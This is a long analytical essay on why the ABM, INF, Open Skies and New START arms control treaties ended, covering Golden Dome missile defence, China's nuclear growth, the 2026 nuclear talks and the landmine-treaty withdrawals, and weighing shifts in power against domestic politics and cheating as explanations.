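The defence that followed was small. By December 2021 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which had hit their targets in 11 of 19 tests. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, gives these figures in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2021) and thinks the system would do much worse in war. No test had used a target as fast as a North Korean missile aimed at the lower 48 states, or more than one long-range missile at once. The only test at night had failed. Crews launched an upgraded interceptor in another test in December 2023.

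In January 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order calling for a far larger defence against all kinds of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, would include interceptors in orbit.

| | ABM Treaty after 1974 | System in place by 2021 | Golden Dome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of the whole country | Banned | Yes, against a small attack | Yes, eventually against any attacker under the 2025 order |
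| Interceptors on the ground | 100 at one site | 44 at sites in two states | Builds on existing systems |
| Interceptors in space | Banned, including tests | None | Flight tests due to begin in 2027 |

In September 2026, the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, described a more modest start, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A first stage, due by 2028, would link existing systems to stop an attack by a smaller state or a surprise strike on US leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technologies. Twelve contractors had already passed ground tests for the space interceptors.

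Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system matching the executive order would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The Pentagon had not shared its plans, so CBO estimated the cost of its own design, and the two figures may describe different systems. Space-based interceptors account for about 70 per cent of the cost of buying CBO's version. To reach a missile within minutes of launch, they must orbit so low that atmospheric drag limits each satellite to about five years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the design would therefore need 7,800 satellites at the start and nearly 1,600 replacements every year.

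CBO said that even that system could not stop a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack, and that it might encourage an adversary to launch a larger attack instead of a small one (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*).

Congress has not committed to funding Golden Dome. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports Guetlein's warning that the programme would probably end without extra money. In November 2026, Republican-led Senate appropriators cut a $17 billion request for it in their draft bill (Lawrence 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers $9.4 billion in regular funding for projects the administration had wanted to fund through a separate bill. As in 1969, the scale of the defence may depend more on Congress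 than on any treaty.

### Did leaving cause an arms race?

Acton argues that leaving the treaty gained the United States little and provoked Russia and China. In 2018 Putin unveiled a long-range hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and said they were a response to the treaty's end. A glider manoeuvres within the atmosphere, so it is harder to intercept than an ordinary warhead, which follows a predictable path. Acton notes that Russia first tested its glider in about 2004, two years after the withdrawal. China has put multiple warheads on some of its missiles, and in 2021 it twice tested a weapon that enters orbit before releasing a glider. An American general said in 2020 that China wanted to be sure that weapons surviving a first strike could get through American defences.

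Acton also says that withdrawal was unnecessary, because the 100 interceptors permitted in North Dakota would have protected the country about as well as the 44 now deployed. This is legally doubtful, since Article I barred both parties from building the base for a nationwide defence. Acton's claim also weakens the argument that withdrawal provoked an arms race. If a lawful system would have worked about as well, Russia and China would have faced a similar defence under the treaty, and withdrawal could have provoked them only by removing the limits on what the United States might build next. Acton does say that they fear future defences more than present ones, and Golden Dome gives that fear some basis.

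The opposing view is that Russia and China would have built these forces anyway. Edelman does not answer Acton directly, but his history lends some support to that view. He writes that relations with Russia remained good after the withdrawal and began to decline steeply in 2003. He blames the Iraq War, the uprisings in Georgia and Ukraine that Putin saw as American-backed regime change, and an increasingly authoritarian government in Moscow. He treats the rise of China as a separate cause of arms control's decline.

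The weapons' start dates offer one test of these views. A glider ready to fly in 2004 was probably in development before the United States gave notice, so the withdrawal probably did not start the programme. Russia might still have begun it because of earlier American plans for missile defence, which would support Acton's view of defences but weaken his case against leaving the treaty. Russian budgets and design approvals from before December 2001 would help settle the question. Putin's 2018 speech is weaker evidence, because it came sixteen years after the exit and contradicts his assurance at the time of the exit that Russia was safe.

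The weapons' designs support Acton more strongly, at least for Russia. With well over a thousand ordinary warheads ready to fire, Russia had little need for a nuclear-powered torpedo unless it feared a much better American defence or wanted the prestige. China's nuclear build-up is harder to interpret. Edelman quotes an American official who said in 2021 that it had accelerated in the past year and would add many missile silos. More silos help a country overwhelm a defence, but they also help it survive a first strike or match its rivals' status. American interceptors had been in place for well over a decade by then, so a simple reaction to their deployment would have come sooner.

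Chinese planning documents could show which of these motives mattered, but they are secret. Acton recommends that the United States offer to limit its homeland defences in return for cuts, and such an offer would be a more practical test. If Russia and China refused a credible offer, missile defence would look less like the reason for their new weapons. Their reaction to Golden Dome may also be informative, particularly if Congress cuts the programme and their plans stay the same.

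## Why did the INF, Open Skies and New START treaties end?

The United States and Russia also abandoned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and New START between 2019 and 2026. China belonged to none of them, but its growing missile force and nuclear arsenal became one of the main reasons the United States wanted different agreements.

### A ban on a whole class of missiles

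In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could carry three warheads 4,000 km. It could reach most of Western Europe but not the United States, and some European leaders doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe and to seek a treaty limiting such weapons on both sides. President Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give them up altogether, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987.

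The INF Treaty banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The ban had no end date, but inspections ended in May 2001. After that, each side had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence to check compliance.

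The INF ban came to disadvantage Russia more than the United States. Other countries could still build the missiles, and in 2014 a Russian deputy defence minister, Anatoly Antonov, said almost 30 countries had them, most of them close to Russia. The United States had no neighbours with these missiles, and its larger navy could carry missiles of the same range.

### The 9M729

Russia began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. It exploited an INF Treaty rule that let either side test sea-launched or air-launched missiles from land, at any range, if the launcher was fixed and built only for tests. Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, then fired it from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test looked lawful, but together they let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a banned range. In *Director of National Intelligence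 Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, a 2018 statement from the US intelligence director's office, Coats said the tests appeared "purposefully designed to disguise" what Russia was doing.

American intelligence noticed the missile tests in 2008. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in 2013 and formally accused it of a violation in July 2014. Some senators suspected the administration of keeping quiet so that the Senate would approve New START in 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, replied that analysts initially had no reason to think the missile was ground-launched. Her explanation is plausible, because the violation became clear only after analysts connected two sets of tests. By then Russia had spent several years developing the missile without an American response.

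Russia denied the charge throughout, but its account changed. After the United States published the missile's Russian name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed, but described it as an upgraded version of a permitted missile and said it had flown less than 480 km in a maximum-range test. In January 2019 Russian officers showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. NATO governments did not attend, and the canister could not have shown how far the missile flew.

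The United States never published its test data, so outsiders cannot check the finding. But American allies received intelligence briefings and became more certain over time. In October 2018 NATO called a violation "the most plausible assessment", and in December its foreign ministers endorsed the American finding outright. The Dutch government also told parliament that its own intelligence confirmed the violation.

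One of Russia's three counter-charges was that the target missiles the United States used in missile defence tests violated the INF treaty. These missiles had never carried weapons, however, and the treaty allowed the use of old rocket stages for research. Another was that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, an unmanned vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift. The United States replied that a drone releases its weapons and returns, while a missile destroys itself.

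Russia's third complaint concerned the missile defence site in Romania, which opened in 2016. The site launched its interceptors from a version of the Mk-41, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States said that the land version lacked the software and equipment to do so. The Congressional Research Service thought the American legal position was sound, but noted that Russia might be unable to confirm the difference visually. A American test in August 2019 gave Russia's concern some support, because it launched a cruise missile from a Mk-41 on land about two weeks after the treaty ended. Still, the Romanian site cannot explain why Russia began work on the 9M729 about a decade before the site opened.

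### Russian cheating or Chinese missiles?

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing Russia's violation of the treaty and China's absence from it. On 2 February 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* found that neither government had made a serious effort to save the treaty after Trump's announcement.

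Russia was worried about China's missiles before the United States cited them as a reason to leave the INF Treaty. Robert Gates, the former US defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that his Russian counterpart, Sergei Ivanov, told him in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Public records from the time support his account. That year Russia proposed opening the treaty to every country with the kinds of missiles it banned, and the United States backed the idea, but no other country joined. Putin also threatened in 2007 to leave because the United States planned to put missile interceptors in Poland, which the ABM Treaty would have prohibited.

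Russia could have withdrawn openly under the INF Treaty's supreme interests clause, but that would have freed the United States to build the same missiles at once. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Russia may have stayed in to delay an American response while Russia finished its own weapon. In *No Losers*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Perkovich adds that cheating may carry less risk for a government with no free press or competing parties. He also suggests that Russia may have cheated because it thought the military balance had shifted against it since 1987.

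Russian cheating alone does not easily explain the American decision to leave the INF Treaty. The United States had known of the violation for years and stayed in, just as it had stayed in the ABM Treaty after finding an illegal Soviet radar in 1983. In December 2017 the Trump administration offered to drop its planned sanctions and missile research if Russia complied, and a senior official called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability". Earlier that year, Defence Secretary James Mattis had said the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage.

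China's missile force had grown throughout this period. Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that the INF treaty would have prohibited more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles if China had been a party. The Washington Examiner's *A farewell to arms control* reported that by early 2019 American defence intelligence ranked China first in the world in medium- and intermediate-range precision missiles. This shift was real but gradual, so it does not explain why the administration praised the treaty in December 2017 and renounced it ten months later.

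John Bolton's appointment as national security adviser in April 2018 helps to explain the timing. He had helped to take the United States out of the ABM Treaty, and in 2011 he had argued publicly that the INF Treaty should either bind countries such as China or end. China's missiles gave the United States a military reason to leave, but they did not threaten Europe, so they would not have won NATO allies' support on their own. Russia's violation gave Bolton a case the allies could support and made leaving legally and diplomatically easy. If Russia had destroyed the missiles that broke the treaty in 2018, the administration would have found it much harder to leave, though Bolton would probably still have argued for it.

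The American deployments that followed also suggest that China was a reason for leaving the INF Treaty. The US Army sent its new Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks from land, to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in 2025. The United States also agreed to station it in Germany.

### The end of Russia's moratorium

In 2019 Putin promised that Russia would not deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed one such missile, the 9M729. American officials said Russia had four battalions of them by then. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, describes later attempts to make the promise more credible. In 2020 Putin proposed letting inspectors check for the missile in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, if Russians could visit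 the American sites in Romania and Poland. In early 2022 the United States became willing to discuss limits and transparency, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine.

Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry said, in a statement carried by the news agency TASS, that the conditions for restraint had disappeared because American missiles were arriving in Europe and Asia. The Typhon deployments give that explanation some support. But Russia had already fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024, and Putin had announced three days before the statement that serial production had begun. Developing a missile and starting serial production takes longer than the months between the first Typhon deployment to Asia and Putin's announcement, so Russia must have prepared for the end of the moratorium while it was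 still in force.

### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's whole territory and photograph it. A country gave 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived, then submitted a flight plan. The host country inspected the aircraft and cameras and put its own officials on board. It could object to a route on flight safety grounds, but not to hide a military base. The cameras could show objects about 30 cm across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. Each country had to accept a yearly quota of flights, up to 42 each for the United States and for Russia and Belarus combined.

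Russia and the United States accused each other of restricting Open Skies flights. From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 km, saying that a long, winding Polish flight had disrupted civil aviation. It refused flights within 10 km of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, because it regarded them as independent countries outside the treaty. In September 2019 it turned down an American and Canadian request to fly over a large military exercise. The United States responded to the Kaliningrad limit by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrawing overnight stopovers for Russian crews. It also accused Russia of using the flights to identify American infrastructure that Russia might attack in a war.

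The American government gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left on 22 November. In doing so, the administration ignored a law requiring it to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice. France, Germany and several other European members said they shared the American complaints but still found the treaty useful. Germany had recently refitted an Airbus for the treaty's observation flights.

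Russia then asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not share pictures of Russia with the United States and would still allow flights over American bases in Europe. It did not get the guarantees it wanted. In May 2021 the Biden administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December. The other members can still fly over one another's territory, but they can no longer photograph Russia, which was the main purpose of the flights for most of them.

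No shift in the military balance between the United States and Russia explains the American exit from Open Skies. American spy satellites could capture more than the treaty's observation aircraft, and by 2020 private companies sold satellite pictures about as sharp as those from the flights. The United States also had to maintain two ageing aircraft that it would soon have had to replace. It could therefore do well without the treaty, while many allies had no satellites of their own.

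American satellites had also been superior in 1992, yet the United States had promoted the treaty. The flights reassured allies and gave them evidence they could discuss openly. In December 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, American and allied crews flew over Ukraine under the treaty to show support publicly. By 2020, the situation had changed mainly because the administration valued that kind of reassurance less, although cheap satellite pictures also made it easier to dismiss. When Russia gathered troops around Ukraine a year after the American exit, commercial satellite pictures showed the build-up to the public.

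### New START, suspended and expired

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both sides had met the limits by February 2018. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and they exchanged figures on their forces every six months. The treaty had a ten-year term, which the two sides could agree to extend by five years.

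In 2017 Bolton had called for the United States to abandon New START. In 2020 the Trump administration first demanded that China join the talks, then proposed a short extension combined with a freeze on all Russian and American warheads. The two sides could not agree on how to verify the freeze. Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and agreed with Putin to extend the treaty for the full five years, two days before it was due to expire.

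New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel. Putin suspended the treaty on 21 February 2023. He said the West wanted to defeat Russia in Ukraine and had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones, and that it was absurd for Americans to ask to inspect such bases.

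Russia's refusal of New START inspections was an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security, since Russia feared that the United States was also helping Ukraine choose targets. But the first known drone attack on a Russian bomber base came in December 2022, four months after the refusal. Russia may also have hoped to use the treaty as leverage in the war. The balance of strategic nuclear forces had hardly changed. In the last exchange of figures, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420.

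The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid, then stopped providing most of its own data in response. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's caps. American officials later judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead cap and might at times have gone slightly over it, but without inspections they could not be sure.

| | Before March 2020 | From the suspension to expiry | Since 5 February 2026 |
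|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on weapons | Binding | Legally in force, and both sides promised to observe them | None |
| Inspections | Up to 18 a year by each side | None | None |
| Exchange of figures | Every six months | None | None |

New START lost most of its monitoring three years before its caps expired. Putin's offer to keep the caps for another year did not include inspections, so the caps would have remained largely unmonitored.

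Accounts differ on what happened to Putin's offer. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a press report that American envoys had reached a handshake deal with Russia to respect the limits for six months while talks began. In December, Arms Control Today wrote that Trump had turned down the offer and that no negotiations had followed. Both accounts may be true if the envoys' deal was only informal. In August, when the six months would have ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington was refusing dialogue under current conditions.

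Lewis and Stein pointed out that an informal agreement without inspections or agreed definitions would let either country do almost whatever it wanted. The United States can add warheads to its submarine missiles, for example, and Russia would not know how many. The United States can probably also reopen the four launch tubes it disabled on each submarine to comply with New START. Since the treaty expired, outsiders have had only estimates of total stockpiles, from which they can learn little about how many warheads are on missiles and ready to fire.

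### Nuclear talks in 2026

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, held one of their occasional consultations in New York in October 2026. None has publicly described the results. American and Chinese officials had also been meeting quietly about China's growing arsenal and an American allegation that China carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) recounts a CNN report that China had proposed exchanging visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, which senior Chinese officials denied. Days after that report, an American official repeated the testing allegation at a public event that several diplomatic observers described as "confrontational".

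The Shenzhen summit of 19 November produced no arms control commitments. Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi repeated the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that nobody can win a nuclear war. Their declaration included no weapons cuts and no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). Putin acknowledged afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China's foreign minister said officials from the three countries would continue to coordinate. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida.

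### Should China join the next treaty?

The American government wants China in any new agreement. By the Pentagon's estimates, China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by the middle of the decade, and could have more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress warned that the United States would soon face two nuclear rivals of similar strength and urged it to prepare to deploy warheads from storage. The commission's report, published more than two years before New START expired, is good evidence that expectations about China shaped American thinking. An agreement would be difficult because American planners want enough forces to deter Russia and China at the same time, and Perkovich doubts that either country would accept an American force larger than its own for that purpose.

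China has long replied that its arsenal is too small to limit and that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. A treaty that froze all three arsenals would leave China with about an eighth of the American total, a far lower ratio than the 60 per cent that the Japanese navy resented. A treaty that gave all three the same limit as New START would let China build many more weapons. China also depends partly on secrecy to protect its smaller force from a first strike, so inspections could harm its security more than that of the other two.

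Xi may have softened this position at Shenzhen. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that his published statement did not repeat the demand for deep cuts before talks. Trump told Fox News the same morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do. If he described the offer accurately, it is less demanding than China's old position, because the United States would still have about five times as many warheads as China. But an omission and a television remark are weak evidence of a policy change. The United States and China last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

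Russia has been willing to keep limits with the United States alone. If a new treaty included more countries, Russia would want British and French weapons to count too, since both countries are American allies. Russian officials once cited Chinese missiles as a reason to leave the INF Treaty, but Russia has little reason to press China to join a new treaty, since China has supported the Russian economy during the war in Ukraine.

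Some proposals would not require China to accept a permanently smaller arsenal. Perkovich suggests that the United States offer to limit its missile interceptors if China limits its missiles with ranges above 500 km. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposes that all five powers freeze their long-range missiles and bombers while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would be quicker to agree on than a treaty, but China would have to stop expanding its forces while its rivals were still far ahead. Perkovich also warns that American governments sometimes propose terms they know a rival will reject, because a failed offer helps them win money for new weapons.

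### Did one exit lead to the next?

Open Skies is the clearest case of one exit causing another. When the United States left, Russia lost much of what it gained from the treaty because it could no longer fly over American territory. US allies could still fly over Russia and might share their pictures with Washington. Russia stayed for more than a year, sought guarantees and left only after the United States refused to return, which suggests that it would probably have remained if the United States had.

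The links between different treaties are weaker, but the end of the INF Treaty did leave ground-launched missiles just below New START's range unrestricted. The INF Treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges up to 5,500 km, and New START covered land-based ballistic missiles that fly farther. Russia had already tested a missile, the RS-26, on both sides of that limit, at about 5,800 km in one test and about 2,050 km in others. The Pentagon describes the Oreshnik as a development of that missile. Without the INF Treaty, a state can avoid a cap on long-range missiles by building slightly shorter-range ones, so a successor to New START would have to cover more weapons and would be harder to negotiate.

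William Perry, a former US defence secretary, told the Washington Examiner in 2019 that treaties give rivals regular meetings at which to discuss their disagreements, and that the United States and Russia were losing these "one by one". The INF Treaty's record offers only limited support for the value of such meetings. Its special commission for resolving disputes met in 2016 and 2017, and both meetings failed because Russia would not admit that its missile violated the treaty.

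The extension of New START is the strongest evidence against the idea that each treaty exit led to the next. By February 2021 the INF Treaty had ended and the United States had left Open Skies, yet Biden and Putin extended New START within two weeks of Biden's inauguration. The exits during Trump's first term may have come close together largely because the same few officials disliked several treaties.

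Worsening relations explain more about why the treaties ended. Woolf (2026) observes in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that the treaties requiring deep cuts coincided with improving relations between Washington and Moscow from the 1980s. But after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States ended its talks with Russia on nuclear stability, and Russia refused inspections and then suspended New START.

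But hostility explains the suspension of New START better than it explains the expiry. By 2026 Trump was calling Putin his friend and had rejected new sanctions on Russia, and Putin had publicly offered to keep the caps. The two were on better terms than Biden and Putin had been in 2021, when their countries renewed the treaty. The American demand for a new treaty that included China, which Trump had also made in 2020, is a better explanation for the expiry.

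## Was it the shift in power that ended these treaties?

A shift in power helps explain most of these endings but does not fully explain any of them. Some of the states that left were the stronger party and some were the weaker, and neither exit from Open Skies followed a clear change in the military balance. The table leaves out the 1936 naval treaty, which ended because of war, and adds five European states that decided in 2025 to leave the international ban on landmines.

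| Treaty, and who left | Strength against main rival | Rising or falling | Had the shift happened? | Open or secret | What else was at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, Part V: Germany | Weaker | Rising from 1933 | Mostly expected | Secret, then open in 1935 | Imposed terms; Hitler; divided Allies |
| Washington and London naval treaties: Japan | Weaker overall, nearly level in some ships | Had risen, about to fall | Expected | Open | Fleet Faction's control of the navy; demand for equal rank |
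| ABM: United States | Far stronger | Had risen since 1991 | Yes | Open | Missiles of smaller states; support in Congress for a national defence |
| INF: Russia, by cheating | Weaker | Losing ground to neighbours with missiles | In part | Secret | Wish to delay an American response |
| INF: United States | Stronger than Russia | Losing ground to China | Yes, gradually | Open | Russia's violation; Bolton's appointment |
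| Open Skies: United States | Stronger | No clear change | No shift | Open | Disputes over flights; better satellites |
| Open Skies: Russia | Weaker | No clear change | No shift | Open | The American exit |
| New START: Russia, by suspension | About level | No clear change | No shift in nuclear forces | Open | War in Ukraine |
| New START: United States, by letting it expire | About level with Russia, far ahead of China | Losing ground to China | Mostly expected | Open | Demand for a treaty that included China |
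| Landmine ban: five states bordering Russia | Weaker | Unclear | Expected, if at all | Open | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |

A rising state may leave because it has outgrown its limits, and a state that expects to fall behind may leave while it is still ahead. Both ideas are reasonable, but anyone who accepts both can explain almost every exit afterwards, because the balance between large states is always shifting. A stricter version of the power explanation can be tested. It predicts that a state will leave soon after its prospects outside the treaty become better than its prospects inside.

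Japan comes closest to fitting this prediction. Its share of American naval strength was near its peak and due to fall, and it gave notice two days before the deadline for ending the Washington treaty in 1936. As predicted, the United States was the party that left the ABM Treaty, but it did so ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed. China had been adding missiles for many years before the United States left the INF Treaty, and American officials were still praising that treaty ten months before Trump renounced it. Germany never gained from the Versailles limits, so the important change was how much it feared the Allies. New START expired on the date set in the treaty.

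### Politics, cheating, outsiders and obsolete limits

Changes of government or faction explain the timing better than shifts in power do. Japan accepted an unequal naval ratio in 1930 and rejected one in 1934, after the treaty's supporters had lost their posts. Biden extended New START within two weeks of taking office, though the balance of forces was the same as under Trump. Republican presidents took the United States out of the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties and let New START expire, but party alone does not explain this, since Republicans had also signed the first three.

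Domestic politics does less to explain why later governments did not return to the treaties. Barack Obama did not try to restore the ABM Treaty, and Biden refused to rejoin Open Skies. They may have agreed that the treaties had lost their value. But American presidents need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty and in practice have left treaties without asking it, so returning is much harder than leaving. A change of government also does not explain the secret violations. German governments of several parties tolerated evasion in the 1920s, and Putin was president or prime minister throughout the development of the 9M729.

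The United States left the INF and Open Skies treaties after Russia cheated, and Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, gives the violations as the reason for both exits. Yet the United States had stayed in the ABM Treaty despite the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, and in the INF Treaty for years despite Russia's 9M729 missile. Britain and France tolerated German violations for longer. Cheating had little to do with Japan's exit, the American exit from the ABM Treaty or the expiry of New START.

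A shift in power may also explain the cheating. If Russia built the 9M729 missile because its neighbours' missiles had changed the balance around it, then the shift led to the cheating, and the two explanations are compatible.

Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, argues more broadly that arms control fails because the United States wants to preserve the existing world order while Russia and China want to replace it, and no treaty can reconcile those aims. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. This plausibly explains why rivals have signed so little in the 2020s, but it does not fit the older treaties well. The United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries when they signed the ABM Treaty, and the United States left it when relations with Russia were unusually good.

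The growth of powers outside the treaty explains more of the cases. Missiles held by smaller states were a factor in the American exit from the ABM Treaty, and China's forces were a factor in the endings of the INF Treaty and New START. Outside powers do not explain the end of Versailles or Open Skies, and they explain little about Japan's exit from the naval treaties, because its admirals were preparing to fight the United States, which was also a party.

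Whether this is a rival explanation depends on how power is defined. If the balance of power includes outside states that a party fears, then China's growth is a shift in power, and it explains the American side of the INF and New START endings. If the balance includes only the treaty's own parties, shifts in power explain Japan's exit fairly well, the American exit from the ABM Treaty in part, and the other endings poorly.

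New technology made few of the limits obsolete before the treaties ended. Aircraft carriers overtook battleships only after Japan had left the naval treaties, and when it left, its admirals were still planning for a decisive battle between battleships. The United States left the ABM Treaty before it had a missile defence that worked reliably. Technology explains the end of Open Skies better than it explains the others, because satellites could replace many of the flights, though not for allies without satellites.

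Most of these exits required a motive and a government willing to act on it. Shifts in power, among the parties or outside the treaty, often gave governments the motive, and domestic politics usually determined when they acted.

### The problem with studying only failures

Every treaty in the table has ended except the landmine ban and Open Skies, which remain in force without the states that left. Looking only at treaties that ended can make shifts in power seem more dangerous to treaties than they are.

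Suppose that nine out of ten treaties that collapsed had first been through a shift in power, and that thirty-six out of forty treaties that survived had been through a shift of the same size. The share is 90 per cent in both groups, so knowing that power had shifted would not help anyone predict which treaties would end.

A different bias works in the opposite direction. States that foresee a large shift in power may never sign a treaty, as the theory of commitment problems predicts. The treaties that exist would then come mostly from rivals who expected the balance to stay fairly steady, and a study of signed treaties would understate the danger that power shifts pose to agreements.

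### Treaties that outlived a shift in power

The Rush-Bagot agreement of 1817 limited the United States and Britain to a few small warships on the Great Lakes and Lake Champlain, each with a single cannon. It is still in force, although the United States has since gone from being much the weaker naval power to much the stronger one.

The Rush-Bagot agreement nearly ended in 1864, when Confederate agents raided a town in Vermont from Canada and the United States gave the required six months' notice that it would withdraw. It changed its mind before the six months were up. Both sides exceeded the limits at times. In the 1840s the United States launched an iron warship several times heavier than the agreement allowed, and during the Second World War it agreed with Canada, in an exchange of letters, to relax the rules for warships built on the lakes.

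The agreement survived partly because it came to matter little. The United States could have invaded Canada by land, so a few ships on the lakes would not have decided a war. Limits that no longer matter militarily may be easy to keep, which is another reason to doubt that obsolescence usually ends treaties.

START I is a better test, because it limited weapons that both sides cared about. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991 and agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces to 6,000 warheads each under the treaty's counting rules. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, leaving its long-range nuclear weapons in four countries. In 1992 all four became parties, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory. The treaty came into force in December 1994 and expired on schedule fifteen years later.

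START I survived Russia's decline, but the ABM Treaty did not. Russia's weakness made it easier for the United States to leave either treaty, but the United States wanted to leave only the ABM Treaty, which stood in the way of missile defences that many American politicians wanted. START I gave the United States inspections in Russia and helped to remove nuclear weapons from three new states. Russia also had good reason to keep START I, since it could not afford to maintain its Soviet arsenal and the treaty required American cuts too.

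The Biological Weapons Convention has survived large-scale cheating. It opened for signature in 1972 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspections. After joining, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992, yet no state left the convention because of it, and more than 180 states now belong. The United States had little to gain by leaving. It had already decided in 1969 to give up biological weapons, largely because it thought them of little military use when it had nuclear ones.

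The convention stayed in force throughout the years when one of its most powerful members was breaking it, so a treaty's survival may be weak evidence that it restrains its members.

### The landmine withdrawals

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans anti-personnel mines. Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined in the next two years, and Finland and Poland followed from 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2025). Reuters reported in 2025 that all five had approved withdrawal, citing the increased military danger from Russia (*Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*).

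The three Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG, and Finland left on 10 January 2026. Poland's exit was due to take effect on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls these the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Russia never joined the ban, so these countries had given up mines for years while the neighbour they feared most kept them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed what they were willing to risk. Delval and Rogers date the countries' reconsideration of the treaty to that invasion. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states gave as their reason the growing threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus.

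It is less clear that the balance of power had moved against these countries. Russia had lost a great many soldiers and vehicles in Ukraine, and Finland had gained NATO's protection in 2023. They mainly learned about Russia's intentions from the invasion. They also saw how much mines could slow an attacking army, which made the ban seem a greater military disadvantage. Finland had suggested in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, that it might leave, but it waited eleven years to do so. If these governments expected Russia to rebuild its army after the war in Ukraine, an expected shift in power also played some part.

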